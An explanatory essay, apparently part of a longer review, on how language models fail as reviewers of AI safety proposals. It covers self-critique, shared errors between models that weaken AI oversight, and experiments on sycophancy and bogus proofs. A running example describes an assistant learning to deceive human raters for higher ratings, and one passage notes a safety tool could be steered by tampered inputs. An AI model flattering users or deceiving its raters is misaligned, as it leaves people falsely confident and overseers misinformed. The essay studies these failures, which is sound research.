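Graydon and Lehman's most important objection concerns the people who use the tools. An engineer who used to write the argument now has to supervise a machine that writes it, which is a different task, and nobody knows how well engineers do it. Graydon and Lehman regard the thinking as the hard part of writing a safety case, and worry that automation will make it harder and tempt people to skimp on it. They want experiments that measure how the engineer and model perform together, and compare the results with realistic alternatives. One alternative that takes very little effort is a checklist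 of common defeaters, which the taxonomy by Gohar, Hunter and colleagues could supply.

Part of Graydon and Lehman's critique may be out of date, because the works they surveyed used models from early 2025 or before, and newer models do much better in tests with planted errors. But the later studies share some of the weaknesses the critique describes. Yu and colleagues relied on published cases and one assessor, and Raeisdanaei and colleagues used a textbook example. Better models also don't settle the question about supervision, because if mistakes become rarer, a supervisor might well pay less attention and catch fewer of them.

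### Cheap objections and human filters

Viger argues that a model's mistakes do less harm when its job is to raise doubts, because hallucinations then "create false doubt rather than false confidence". Suppose an engineer asks whether a car's automatic braking is safe at night, and the model answers yes, citing infrared sensors that the car doesn't have. If the engineer believes this, they could approve a dangerous car. If the model instead invented an objection, the engineer would only waste some time or be too cautious.

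This is a good reason to ask a model for objections instead of a verdict. The extra reading also seems acceptable. At an adoption rate of 32%, a practitioner reads about three suggestions for each one worth keeping, and the practitioners in Viger's study found the suggestions clear, concise and easy to review. They thought the tool was especially useful as a sanity check after they had done a first pass themselves.

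The argument is stronger for a single objection than for a list. In the method Viger uses, engineers gain confidence in a case by answering its defeaters, so a defeater that first creates doubt can later add confidence. That added confidence is undeserved if the defeater was irrelevant. An author who answers 30 shallow objections may well feel that the proposal has survived a hard test.

The plan also depends on who does the filtering. Viger's practitioners had experience with safety cases. A newcomer sorting objections to the approval-rating proposal might keep the request for raters from more countries, which is easy to satisfy, and dismiss the point about deception as speculative.

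Bloomfield, a safety researcher at City St George's, University of London, points out that people also struggle to produce good safety cases, and asks whether inspectors have enough time to do a credible job. Yu and colleagues say that reviewers facing hundreds of pages may check the presentation more than the argument. A fair test would therefore compare the model with a busy reviewer near the end of a long document. By that standard, even the older models might be useful.

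But Bloomfield also thinks some of the struggle is worthwhile. Under Britain's nuclear safety principles, an organisation uses a safety case to show that it understands its own system, and Bloomfield suggests people build this understanding by searching for defeaters themselves. If so, a tool that finds defeaters for them could improve the safety case but leave the team with a poorer understanding of the system. A newcomer could lose even more than an engineering team, because much of the value of a first proposal is in learning to find such flaws.

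### How a long list can look complete

Bloomfield asked ChatGPT and Gemini to find defeaters for claims from an engineering project's report. The two lists covered many of the same risks, including unreliable tools, incomplete requirements and human error. Neither list contained the defeater that Bloomfield considered most important, although both included the general class it belonged to.

A general entry can be worse than an obvious gap, because it makes a problem look covered. ChatGPT listed the risk that an overly abstract model of the system could hide real defects. Gemini named the model and listed timing and hardware failures as omissions. An engineer can investigate those omissions, but might answer ChatGPT's entry with an equally general assurance and look no further.

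A long list is also weak evidence of a thorough search. GPT-4o produced 50 loss scenarios for the aircraft brakes because the prompt asked for 50, and nearly half of them described hazards of other systems. Suppose a proposal has ten serious weaknesses, and a model lists 40 objections that include seven of them. The author could address all 40 and truthfully report that no objection remains open, but the other three weaknesses would remain and would not be in the record.

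Bloomfield also used the overlap between the two lists to make a rough capture-recapture estimate of the total number of defeaters. The estimate was about 70 based on a list of about 40 defeaters, and about 30 based on the 20 most important. Bloomfield calls these figures speculative, and shared blind spots probably make them too low.

STPA gives an author a better way to see gaps, because the author asks the same four questions about every control action. In the approval-rating proposal, the raters control the assistant by giving it ratings. One of the questions is whether performing the action could be dangerous. A high rating would obviously do harm if the rater believed a false report of success. A newcomer could ask a model to fill in a grid of control actions and questions, then look for empty or vague cells. The grid covers only what is on the diagram, so a missing controller would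 still go unnoticed.

### Confirmation bias in safety cases

Engineers worried about false confidence in safety cases long before they had language models. In 2011 Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer whose theory of accidents underlies STPA, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. To counter this confirmation bias, Leveson proposed having analysts try to show how the system could be unsafe.

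The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In 2006, after contractors had completed a safety case for the fleet, one caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and had treated the safety case largely as paperwork. A newcomer who is sure that an idea works can likewise treat an AI review as a formality to complete before posting.

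John Rushby, a computer scientist who works with Bloomfield on safety cases, has suggested that a systematic search for defeaters could counteract confirmation bias. A model could help by raising doubts that a team has avoided. But the team still writes the prompt and decides which answers count, so the bias can return at either point.

In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) warn that engineers often document defeaters so poorly that a team could game an audit and project false confidence. They propose a standard record of who raised each defeater and how, why the team accepted or dismissed it, and what risk remains. They have tried the format on two safety cases but haven't yet tested it with users.

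The tools need similar scrutiny. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI-assisted safety tool and finds hazards that an ordinary analysis of the target system would miss. For example, someone could email a report while the tool's checks still show unresolved errors, or tamper with the system description and so steer the whole analysis.

People who write safety proposals could borrow the standard record with almost no extra work. If the newcomer writes down why each of the model's objections doesn't matter, a more experienced reader can check the reasons in a few minutes. That reader would probably notice right away if one of the reasons was that raters can usually tell when an assistant is lying.

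## Self-critique and errors that models share

When a newcomer drafts a proposal with a chatbot and then asks the same chatbot to review it, the chatbot may miss a flaw for the same reason it introduced the flaw. Switching to a different chatbot may not solve this, because models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

### Draft, critique and revision

Self-critique, a model's review of its own output, usually has three steps. The newcomer asks a model to write up the approval-rating proposal, list the problems with it, and then revise it using that list. The model gets no new information between steps. If it assumed in the draft that raters can recognise a false report, it may well assume the same in the critique.

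*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this procedure on questions with known answers. GPT-4 initially solved 95.5% of a sample of school mathematics problems, but only 91.5% after one round of critique and revision and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's score on multiple-choice questions about common sense fell much further, from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The wrong options were often plausible, and asking the model to look for problems seems to have led it to switch answers.

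Earlier researchers had reported gains from self-critique, but they had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, so it never revised an answer that was already right. When Huang and colleagues used the correct answers in the same way, GPT-4's score on the mathematics problems rose to 97.5%. So GPT-4 could sometimes fix a wrong answer, but it couldn't reliably tell which answers were wrong.

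Newer models do better on at least some tasks. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five models revise their answers without outside feedback. The biggest gains came on logic puzzles where the model must find values that satisfy a list of conditions. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. The last two columns of the table are shares of all questions.

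| Task and model | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| Logic puzzles, Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0% | 100% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 34.5% | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| Expert-level questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 35.4% | 10.6% | 9.3% |

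On the harder questions, the models spoiled about as many answers as they fixed. Stav and colleagues also had AI judges rate how easy it was to check answers to each kind of reasoning question, and self-correction helped more where checking was easier (a correlation of 0.65). They didn't test long documents, but a safety proposal would presumably fall nearer the bottom of the table than the top.

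In a word game with no single right answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its first clue about 99% of the time, and the changes lowered its score. An author who asks a model to improve a draft should likewise expect changes even if the draft doesn't need them.

### Errors that a model overlooks because they are its own

A model sometimes fails to correct a mistake in its own work that it would correct in someone else's. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested this by putting the same error in either the user's message or the model's own reply, then letting the model continue. Tsui measures this blind spot as one minus the model's success rate on its own errors divided by its success rate on the user's. For example, a model that corrects 80% of the user's errors but only 20% of its own has a blind spot of 75%.

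The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in step-by-step reasoning, and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the open models' blind spot by 89.3% on average, so they evidently could correct themselves but didn't start. Tsui attributes this to the example answers used to train such models, which contain almost no self-corrections, whereas the training data for reasoning models contain many.

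This suggests that reasoning models should have less of a problem, and the evidence mostly supports that. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted wrong claims, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's earlier reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In some trials they also repeated the claim as if it came from the user, a software tool or a stored memory. Claude Sonnet 4 explicitly rejected 53% of the claims when they appeared only in its own reasoning, and 93% when they also came from the user. The reasoning model gpt-oss-20B rejected 77% when they appeared only in its own reasoning, and repeating them from another source made no significant difference. Another reasoning model, Qwen3-30B, improved significantly only when the claim was repeated as a stored memory. Each figure comes from just 30 problems, so the test could have missed smaller effects.

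Chen and colleagues counted a correction only if the model named the wrong claim and rejected it. The model often worked out the right answer without mentioning the mistake. That is fine for someone who only wants the answer, but an author needs to know about the mistake.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) studied a situation closer to an author's. Models wrote fixes for real software problems and rated whether the fixes were correct. In a new conversation, models rated a working fix above a failing one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when they rated their fixes later in the same conversation, and to 89% when they wrote and rated a fix in a single reply. Ratings of failing fixes rose the most. Longer reasoning did not consistently help.

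Pasting a draft into a new conversation before asking for a review probably won't reveal most of its flaws. When Tsui presented models with mistakes they had made naturally, labeled as someone else's work, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The planted errors were much easier to catch because the models often knew how to correct them.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger model did. It suggests that a strong model's remaining errors are deeper and so harder to correct. The models tested are old and the explanation is only a hypothesis, but it is plausible, because a model that has already avoided the mistakes it can easily see will find fewer to correct on a second look.

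### Favouring one's own writing

Another worry is self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from elsewhere. This is hard to measure because a model might also rate its own answers highly when they are better, or when it can't tell good answers from bad ones. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) uses models of similar ability to estimate how much of the apparent bias comes from this inability. Correcting for it removed nearly 99% of the measured self-preference on average on mathematics problems, but seven of eleven models still showed a significant preference for their own answers on multiple-choice knowledge questions.

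Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found no self-preference in a blind test of newer models. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 and then scored all the selections from 1 to 7. GPT-5.5 gave its own selections an average of 5.78 and the others 4.92, but raw scores also reflect how good each model's selections were and how generous each judge was. After adjusting for both, and excluding two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores, Chae and colleagues found an average difference of only 0.003 points between the scores models gave their own selections and those they gave others'.

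The bias returned when the prompt said who had made the selections. All ten judges scored the same selections higher when the prompt called them "your own selection" than when it attributed them to another language model, with an overall difference of about 0.4 points. Khullar and colleagues found that stating who wrote a piece of code made little difference, perhaps because it is easier to judge whether code works than whether a story idea is good. Either way, leaving out who wrote the draft has no downside for an author.

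The story test could not show whether models favour their own style, because the models wrote none of the text. In medicine, where models did write the answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges ranked it. Hiding the models' names barely reduced the effect.

Those medical judges may have ranked their own answers higher than outside judges did because of the content, not the authorship. A model that treats a claim as true when it writes an answer will also treat it as true when it judges that answer. Outside judges that treat the claim as false will rank the answer lower, even if authorship has no effect on any judge's ranking.

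The difference matters to the newcomer because each problem needs a different remedy. Rewriting the draft by hand might stop a model from favouring its own style. But if the draft assumes that raters can recognise false reports and the reviewer makes the same assumption, rewriting won't remove it and the reviewer will still accept it. This can happen even when a person wrote the whole proposal.

### Mistakes that different models share

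If models from different companies made unrelated mistakes, the newcomer could solve most of this by switching chatbots. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two large collections of multiple-choice results. Among the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

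When two models in a collection of 71 both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked among the wrong options at random. In the other collection, of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random. When both models were wrong, pairs from the same company were more likely to choose the same wrong answer, and so were pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies.

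Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so some of this overlap would occur even between people who had never met. The measure also doesn't count how often both models are wrong. It is therefore more useful as evidence that models err for shared reasons than as a forecast of how many flaws two reviewers will both miss.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that takes accuracy into account. They call it CAPA, and its formula is

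κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would choose the same option. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, they would both be right on 64% of questions and make the same mistake on about 1.3%, so the expected agreement is about 65%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, κ is 0.42. A κ of 0 would mean they agree no more often than unrelated models would. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option.

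Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. They also had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others, and the judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%).

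Unanimous agreement among models is still useful when questions have definite answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models from different families unanimously gave a wrong answer on none of 530 mathematics problems and on only six of 198 graduate-level science questions. In one of those six, all four assumed that an absorption line in an astronomical spectrum was the 21-centimetre line of hydrogen, so comparing their answers did not reveal the error.

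Agreement between models is less reliable when the question calls for judgement. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The models' unanimous verdicts were wrong about 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. Three chatbots that all say a safety proposal looks sound could therefore be making the same mistake.

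### Switching to another model

Asking the same model again is the least useful kind of second opinion. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) had 28 models approve or reject items in four tasks, including checking computer programs for faults. They then estimated the correlation between the judgements behind those verdicts. The median was 1.00 for repeated answers from one model, meaning the repeats were almost copies, and about 0.6 for open models from different families.

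Li and Hai asked for a yes-or-no verdict, which can stay the same while the reasons change. Their result therefore doesn't contradict Snyk's finding that Claude's list of security flaws changed from run to run. An author who reruns a review may get new objections to consider, but shouldn't treat a second approval as new evidence.

Having copies of a model argue doesn't fix this either. When Huang and colleagues had copies of GPT-3.5 debate mathematics problems, the group got 83.0% right after producing nine responses, while a majority vote among nine separate answers got 88.2%.

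Using a different model family helps, but less than the correlations suggest. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten AI judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family or prompt style did not remove their shared errors. Li and Hai found no clear effect of model family on how often models wrongly approved the same bad items, after controlling for task and model ability.

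Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why choosing a different family can achieve so little. If two reviewers miss a flaw with probabilities *m*₁ and *m*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss it is

*m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)].

In one of their tests, pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26. If two reviewers each miss 40% of flaws, that change would lower the share that both miss from 25% to 22%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but replacing one reviewer with one that misses 30% would lower that share to 20%. The newcomer may therefore do better by choosing a more capable second model than one from a different family.

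Gorbett and colleagues' own results were no more encouraging. They had 15 open models judge factual claims and used simple classifiers, called probes, to read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one type of probe, both models in a pair accepted 8.9% of the false claims when they came from different families, compared with 9.8% when they came from the same family. With another type, different-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

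They also describe a check that doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. If a model accepts that 61 is less than 72 and, when asked separately, that 61 is more than 72, one of its answers must be wrong. If two models both accept both statements, they share an error. The newcomer could ask each model in one conversation whether raters usually notice false reports, and in another whether they usually miss them. If a model agrees both times, its opinion on that question is worth very little. The check can't detect a model that is consistently wrong.

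### Switching to another method

The most hopeful evidence comes from reviewing systems that work in different ways. Zubeldia and colleagues compared which of the errors planted in their astrophysics papers were found by each of six systems. The correlations between pairs ran from 0.2 to 0.54, where 0 means that two systems find the same errors only as often as chance would predict from their detection rates. The highest correlation was between a hosted reviewing service from Stanford and a pool of three chatbots given a one-sentence request. The structured prompt seems to have made reviewers more alike, since a pool of chatbots and Claude Code, both using it, correlated at 0.48.

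Detections by Skepthical and by Claude Code with the structured prompt correlated at only 0.27, even though the two tools followed much the same instructions and both used Claude Opus 4.7 for at least part of the work. Given their detection rates, the formula above implies that about 17% of the errors were missed by both tools, whereas Skepthical used alone missed 29%.

The correlation was about 0.04 for both numerical errors and citation errors. Both systems were good at finding numerical errors, and together they would have missed only about 2% of them. They were much worse at finding citation errors, and together would still have missed about 40%. Independence helps most when each reviewer is already fairly good. There were only about 45 errors of each type, so the true correlations could be noticeably higher or lower.

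The result of running code doesn't depend on the model's predictions, which is probably why running scripts helped Claude Code find numerical errors. But the model still selects what to run. Zubeldia and colleagues found that when Skepthical's code-based check missed a numerical error, the system had generally never selected that statement for checking. A newcomer could ask a model to verify the average ratings and get a correct program that leaves out the possibility of lying.

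**Retrieved sources** can supply information that a model lacks. Ordinary chatbots were much worse at finding citation errors in astrophysics than in machine learning. Skepthical, which had to read the cited papers, did about equally well in both fields after Zubeldia and colleagues adjusted for the different mix of errors. But it had the same weakness as the code check, and often missed an error because it had not selected that citation for checking.

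An experiment can expose an assumption that the author and every reviewer share. The closest evidence on self-critique is Huang and colleagues' finding that the procedure began to help once something outside the model showed which answers were wrong. In an older study by Littlewood and colleagues, people who tested programs tended to miss different faults from people who read them. The newcomer could give raters a mixture of honest and false reports and count how many false ones they catch. If they catch fewer than five in eight, lying is the better strategy under the example's ratings, whatever the chatbots' verdict on the plan. This test works only for tasks on which somebody knows the truth.

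A human specialist is likely to make different mistakes from a model, although the evidence is indirect. On the sentence-comparison tasks in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the panels of models were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes, compared with 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators. This comparison favours people, since the human majority defined the right answer. Better evidence comes from Ho and colleagues, whose researchers rejected many unsound proposals that models approved. Conversely, Google's paper-checking tool found errors that human experts had missed.

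Specialists can share assumptions too, especially if they trained together or work in the same small field. They may also pick up a model's assumptions if they read its review first. An author who wants an independent opinion should probably send the specialist the proposal alone and share the AI's objections afterwards.

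## Experiments on sycophancy and users' confidence

A model can also pick up the author's opinion from the request, for example if the author says that the idea is theirs or that they are pleased with it. Researchers have tested how such remarks change a model's feedback, and whether agreeable replies make people overconfident. The remarks clearly make models soften their feedback. The effect of agreeable replies on people's confidence is less consistent, and some experiments found none.

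### Feedback on work the user likes

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, devised a test that later researchers have repeated. They asked five chatbots, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems. Then they asked again with an added remark, such as that the user had written the piece or really disliked it, and had GPT-4 judge whether the feedback had become more positive. The feedback often became more positive when users said they had written or liked the piece, and it became more negative when they said they disliked it.

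Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause of sycophancy in 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared to help train a chatbot. Other things being equal, people were somewhat more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's beliefs. They also tended to prefer truthful replies, so training on this data would reward both. The effect of agreement was modest, since no single feature of a reply changed the chance that people preferred it by more than about six percentage points.

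Those chatbots are long out of date, but the behaviour persists. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, repeated the test with GPT-5.4-mini, a small model. The table shows how often each remark made the feedback more positive, excluding ties, so 50% would mean the remark had no effect. In the last column, the model had instructions to put accuracy before agreement.

| Remark added to the request | No special instructions | Told to put accuracy first |
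|---|---|---|
| "I really like" | 94.7% | 65.2% |
| "I wrote" | 79.5% | 64.4% |
| "I did not write" | 45.6% | 48.0% |
| "I really dislike" | 2.2% | 7.1% |

Presenting the work as a stranger's made little difference compared with not saying who wrote it. The newcomer can therefore avoid most of this bias without inventing a stranger, by not saying whose work it is or expressing enthusiasm for it. The accuracy instructions reduced undeserved warmth but did little to reduce undeserved harshness, so pretending to hate a proposal is not a good way to get an honest review.

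These percentages show how often the feedback shifted, not how far it shifted or whether the model named fewer flaws. A review could open with a compliment and still explain why the assistant would learn to lie.

Some measures of sycophancy mostly pick up politeness. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), researchers rewrote people's replies to show that the writer had listened and to phrase points positively. A standard measure then flagged almost every rewritten reply as validating or more positive. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) describes a better comparison. A model judges a post by an unspecified person other than the user, then answers the same post as if the user had written it. The researchers compare the two positions and ignore tone. Their posts concern quarrels and unpopular opinions, but the method would suit safety proposals.

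How often models overpraise also depends on the subject. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave excessive praise in 41.9% of its responses on moral reasoning, but in only 1.3% on economics questions and 0.3% on chemistry questions that had an answer key. GPT-5.4's rate on moral reasoning was 53.9%. The models mostly praised the user's answer rather than the user, which makes the flattery harder to recognise. Safety proposals, like moral questions, have no answer key, so the moral reasoning rates are probably the better guide to how often models would overpraise them.

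Many authors also argue with a review. Naveed and Fain tested how models respond to this kind of pressure, using factual questions on which a simulated user kept defending a different answer. GPT-5.4-mini ended up with the right answer 59.6% of the time by default and 81.9% with the accuracy instructions, which told it to hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason. Its scores without any pressure were about the same either way, so the instructions hadn't made it more knowledgeable. If the newcomer keeps insisting that raters can spot lies, the model may withdraw a correct objection, so a withdrawal is evidence against the objection only if the newcomer gave the model a new reason.

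### Proofs of false theorems

Researchers can measure sycophancy without judging tone by asking a model to prove a false mathematical statement and checking whether it points out the problem or produces a bogus proof. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) turned 501 competition problems into plausible but false theorems. GPT-5 gave bogus proofs for 28.5% of them, the lowest rate among the eleven models tested, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so for 70.1%.

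Part of this sycophancy comes from inability to solve the problem. On problems that required a written proof, GPT-5 went along with 20.8% of the false theorems when it could solve the original problem and 47.2% when it couldn't. A model may therefore be more likely to agree with a safety proposal that it understands poorly.

The best current models have almost stopped producing bogus proofs. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a test that asks models to prove mathematical claims that new papers have just refuted. GPT-6 Astra never claimed a proof in its 168 answers on the August 2026 set. It called the statement false in 77 answers and admitted in the other 91 that it couldn't prove it.

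On the September set, GPT-6.1 Sol claimed a full proof in 2 of 106 attempts at false statements and in 70 of 106 attempts at the corresponding true ones, so a claimed proof was 35 times as likely when the statement was true. Someone who thought a statement had a 0.90 chance of being false could lower that to 0.20 after seeing such a claim, a far larger drop than any clean review in the earlier examples could justify.

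Both bogus proofs answered the same question. GPT-6.1 Sol had relied on a 1996 theorem, but the new paper contains a counterexample to it. That looks like a mistake about the literature rather than flattery, and a less agreeable model would probably have made it too.

The choice of model still matters a lot. BrokenArXiv gives full marks for calling the statement false, two-thirds for admitting failure or openly changing the statement, and none for claiming to prove it as written. In October, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 80.2% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 39.8%. A model that always admitted failure would have scored 66.7%.

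Models probably perform best on proofs. Any proof of a false theorem must contain an error, and a strong model can notice it while working on the proof. But an informal argument for a safety plan contains no step that violates the rules of logic, so a model can keep supplying plausible reasons for the plan.

### Asking for reasons to reject

Petrov and colleagues also told models to check whether a statement was true before proving it. This cut DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of bogus proofs by about 34 percentage points and helped the other models less. It did not eliminate bogus proofs in any model.

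Petrov and colleagues then asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, to prove the opposite of each false theorem. It tried to do so 97.7% of the time, although it had also tried to prove more than half of the false theorems when asked to prove those. They conclude that the model is sycophantic, because it argued for whichever side the user named. That conclusion may be too strong, because a model can follow an instruction to argue for a statement without assessing whether it is true.

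An author who asks an AI for reasons to reject a proposal will get some, whether or not the proposal is sound. The verdict is then very weak evidence of the proposal's quality, as when GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal in the strict test by Ho and colleagues. But the author can still check the objections, and a hostile request may produce some that a friendly one would not.

Models tend to accept claims even when the request is neutral. Dekoninck and colleagues asked three models from early 2026 to decide whether statements were true or false, with no hint of what the user hoped for. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right about 81.3% of the true statements and 60.7% of the false ones. If those rates applied to proposals, its approval would lower the chance that the newcomer's proposal has a fatal flaw from 0.90 to 0.81. The other two models were also more accurate on true statements than on false ones.

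When Dekoninck and colleagues had the same three models criticise and revise their own bogus proofs, the models mostly tried to repair the proof instead of rejecting the statement. The polite review of the approval-rating proposal had the same fault.

### How well-chosen examples mislead

In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, a chatbot could mislead a perfect reasoner with selected true facts if the reasoner believed it was impartial. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) analyze mathematically what happens when such a reasoner sees only examples chosen to fit their current guess.

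The person has some initial evidence, *d*₀, and gives each hypothesis *h* a probability *p*(*h* | *d*₀). They pick their current guess, *g*, with those same probabilities and tell it to the chatbot. An impartial chatbot would ignore *g* and draw its next example, *d*, from the world. After enough examples, the person would settle on whichever hypothesis best matches reality. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws *d* from the examples one would expect if *g* were true.

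Averaged over all the guesses and examples, the person's new belief in *h* is

Σ *p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*) × *p*(*d* | *g*) *p*(*g* | *d*₀), summed over *g* and *d*.

By Bayes' rule, *p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*) is *p*(*d* | *h*) *p*(*h* | *d*₀) divided by the overall probability of seeing *d*. Summing *p*(*d* | *g*) *p*(*g* | *d*₀) over the guesses gives that same overall probability, so the two cancel. This leaves *p*(*h* | *d*₀), the belief the person started with, so on average people learn nothing from the conversation.

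Individuals don't experience it that way. Suppose 100 people see the numbers 2-4-6 and have to work out the rule behind them. They consider two rules, "any even numbers" and "even numbers that go up by two". Each person thinks the narrower rule is 80% likely, so 80 of them guess it and 20 guess the broader one. Assume one in ten sequences of even numbers goes up by two.

The chatbot gives the 80 people a sequence that goes up by two, such as 8-10-12, and their confidence in the narrow rule rises from 80% to about 98%. Of the other 20 people, two also get such a sequence and become equally sure of the narrow rule. The remaining 18 get a sequence like 4-20-6, which rules it out. Average belief in the narrow rule is still 80%, but if the broad rule is correct, 82 people are now nearly certain of something false. If the chatbot had picked even numbers at random for everybody, 90 of the 100 would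 have ruled out the narrow rule straight away.

The newcomer is in a similar position. One hypothesis is that people give high ratings to safe behaviour, and another is that they give them to behaviour that looks safe. If the newcomer asks for examples of safe behaviour getting high ratings, a model can list a dozen true ones, such as a careful medical answer or a refusal to help a burglar, but they all fit both. The newcomer didn't ask for the only kind of case that would distinguish the two hypotheses, one in which behaviour looks safe but isn't.

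The mathematics assumes that the chatbot's examples depend only on the guess. A real model's examples can also reflect some of what it has learned about the world, even when it is being sycophantic.

### The rule-discovery experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested the argument on 557 people recruited online, using a version of psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle. Everyone started with the sequence 2-4-6 and tried to guess the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers had to be even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule, rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct, and then got a new sequence from a chatbot running on GPT-5.1.

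| Sequences that the chatbot gave | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Even numbers from a random list | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Even numbers that broke the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Even numbers that fitted the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Whatever GPT-5.1 chose by default | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who used the default chatbot found the rule a fifth as often as those who got random sequences, and they ended slightly more confident than they began. Their results closely resembled those of people whose chatbot was instructed to confirm every guess. The large fall in confidence after random sequences was mostly justified, because about 70% of that group still hadn't found the rule.

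The advantage of being contradicted is less certain. Sequences that broke people's guesses led to more discoveries than the default chatbot did, but the difference was barely significant on a one-sided test. The difference between these sequences and ones that confirmed every guess could be due to chance. But contradiction reliably lowered people's confidence, even among those who never found the rule. Similarly, a good objection can show the newcomer that a plan fails without suggesting one that would work.

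Praise doesn't seem to have been the main problem. In a fifth group, the chatbot was told to validate people enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, and 11.8% of the group found the rule, no worse than with the default chatbot. Batista and Griffiths suggest that the default model may have treated a guess as a request for help verifying it. If so, a newcomer who asks for less praise will still get examples that fit their plan.

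Uneven dropout makes the figures less exact. In the random-sequence group, 16.1% of people gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. People probably left because they were stuck. But the difference between the groups' results is too large for dropout to explain. Even if a sixth of the random-sequence group had left and all of them would have failed, the discovery rate would still be about 25%. Even if the people with missing ratings hadn't changed their confidence at all, the average fall in confidence would still be about 48 points.

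The artificial task is a bigger limitation. It took about five minutes, nobody cared about the answer, and the chatbot was the only source of evidence. The random sequences were also unusually helpful because every one of them obeyed the true rule, and nobody can give the newcomer a random list of true facts about how future AI systems will behave. The experiment shows that selective examples can produce false confidence, but not how much a typical AI review would produce.

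### Political opinions and quarrels

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied beliefs that people cared about. In three experiments, 3,285 participants had short conversations with chatbots about gun control, abortion, immigration or healthcare. Chatbots instructed to validate people's views made those views more extreme and made people more certain of them, while disagreeable chatbots did the opposite. The sycophantic chatbots also made people more likely to rate themselves better than average on traits such as intelligence.

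In the third experiment, which Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, some chatbots gave facts about the topic while others only validated or disagreed with users. One-sided facts did the most to make people more extreme and certain, while validation did the most to make them enjoy the conversation. This matches the result of the number puzzle, in which the choice of examples mattered more than the compliments.

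People thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. An author could easily make the same mistake with two reviews and dismiss the blunt one as hostile.

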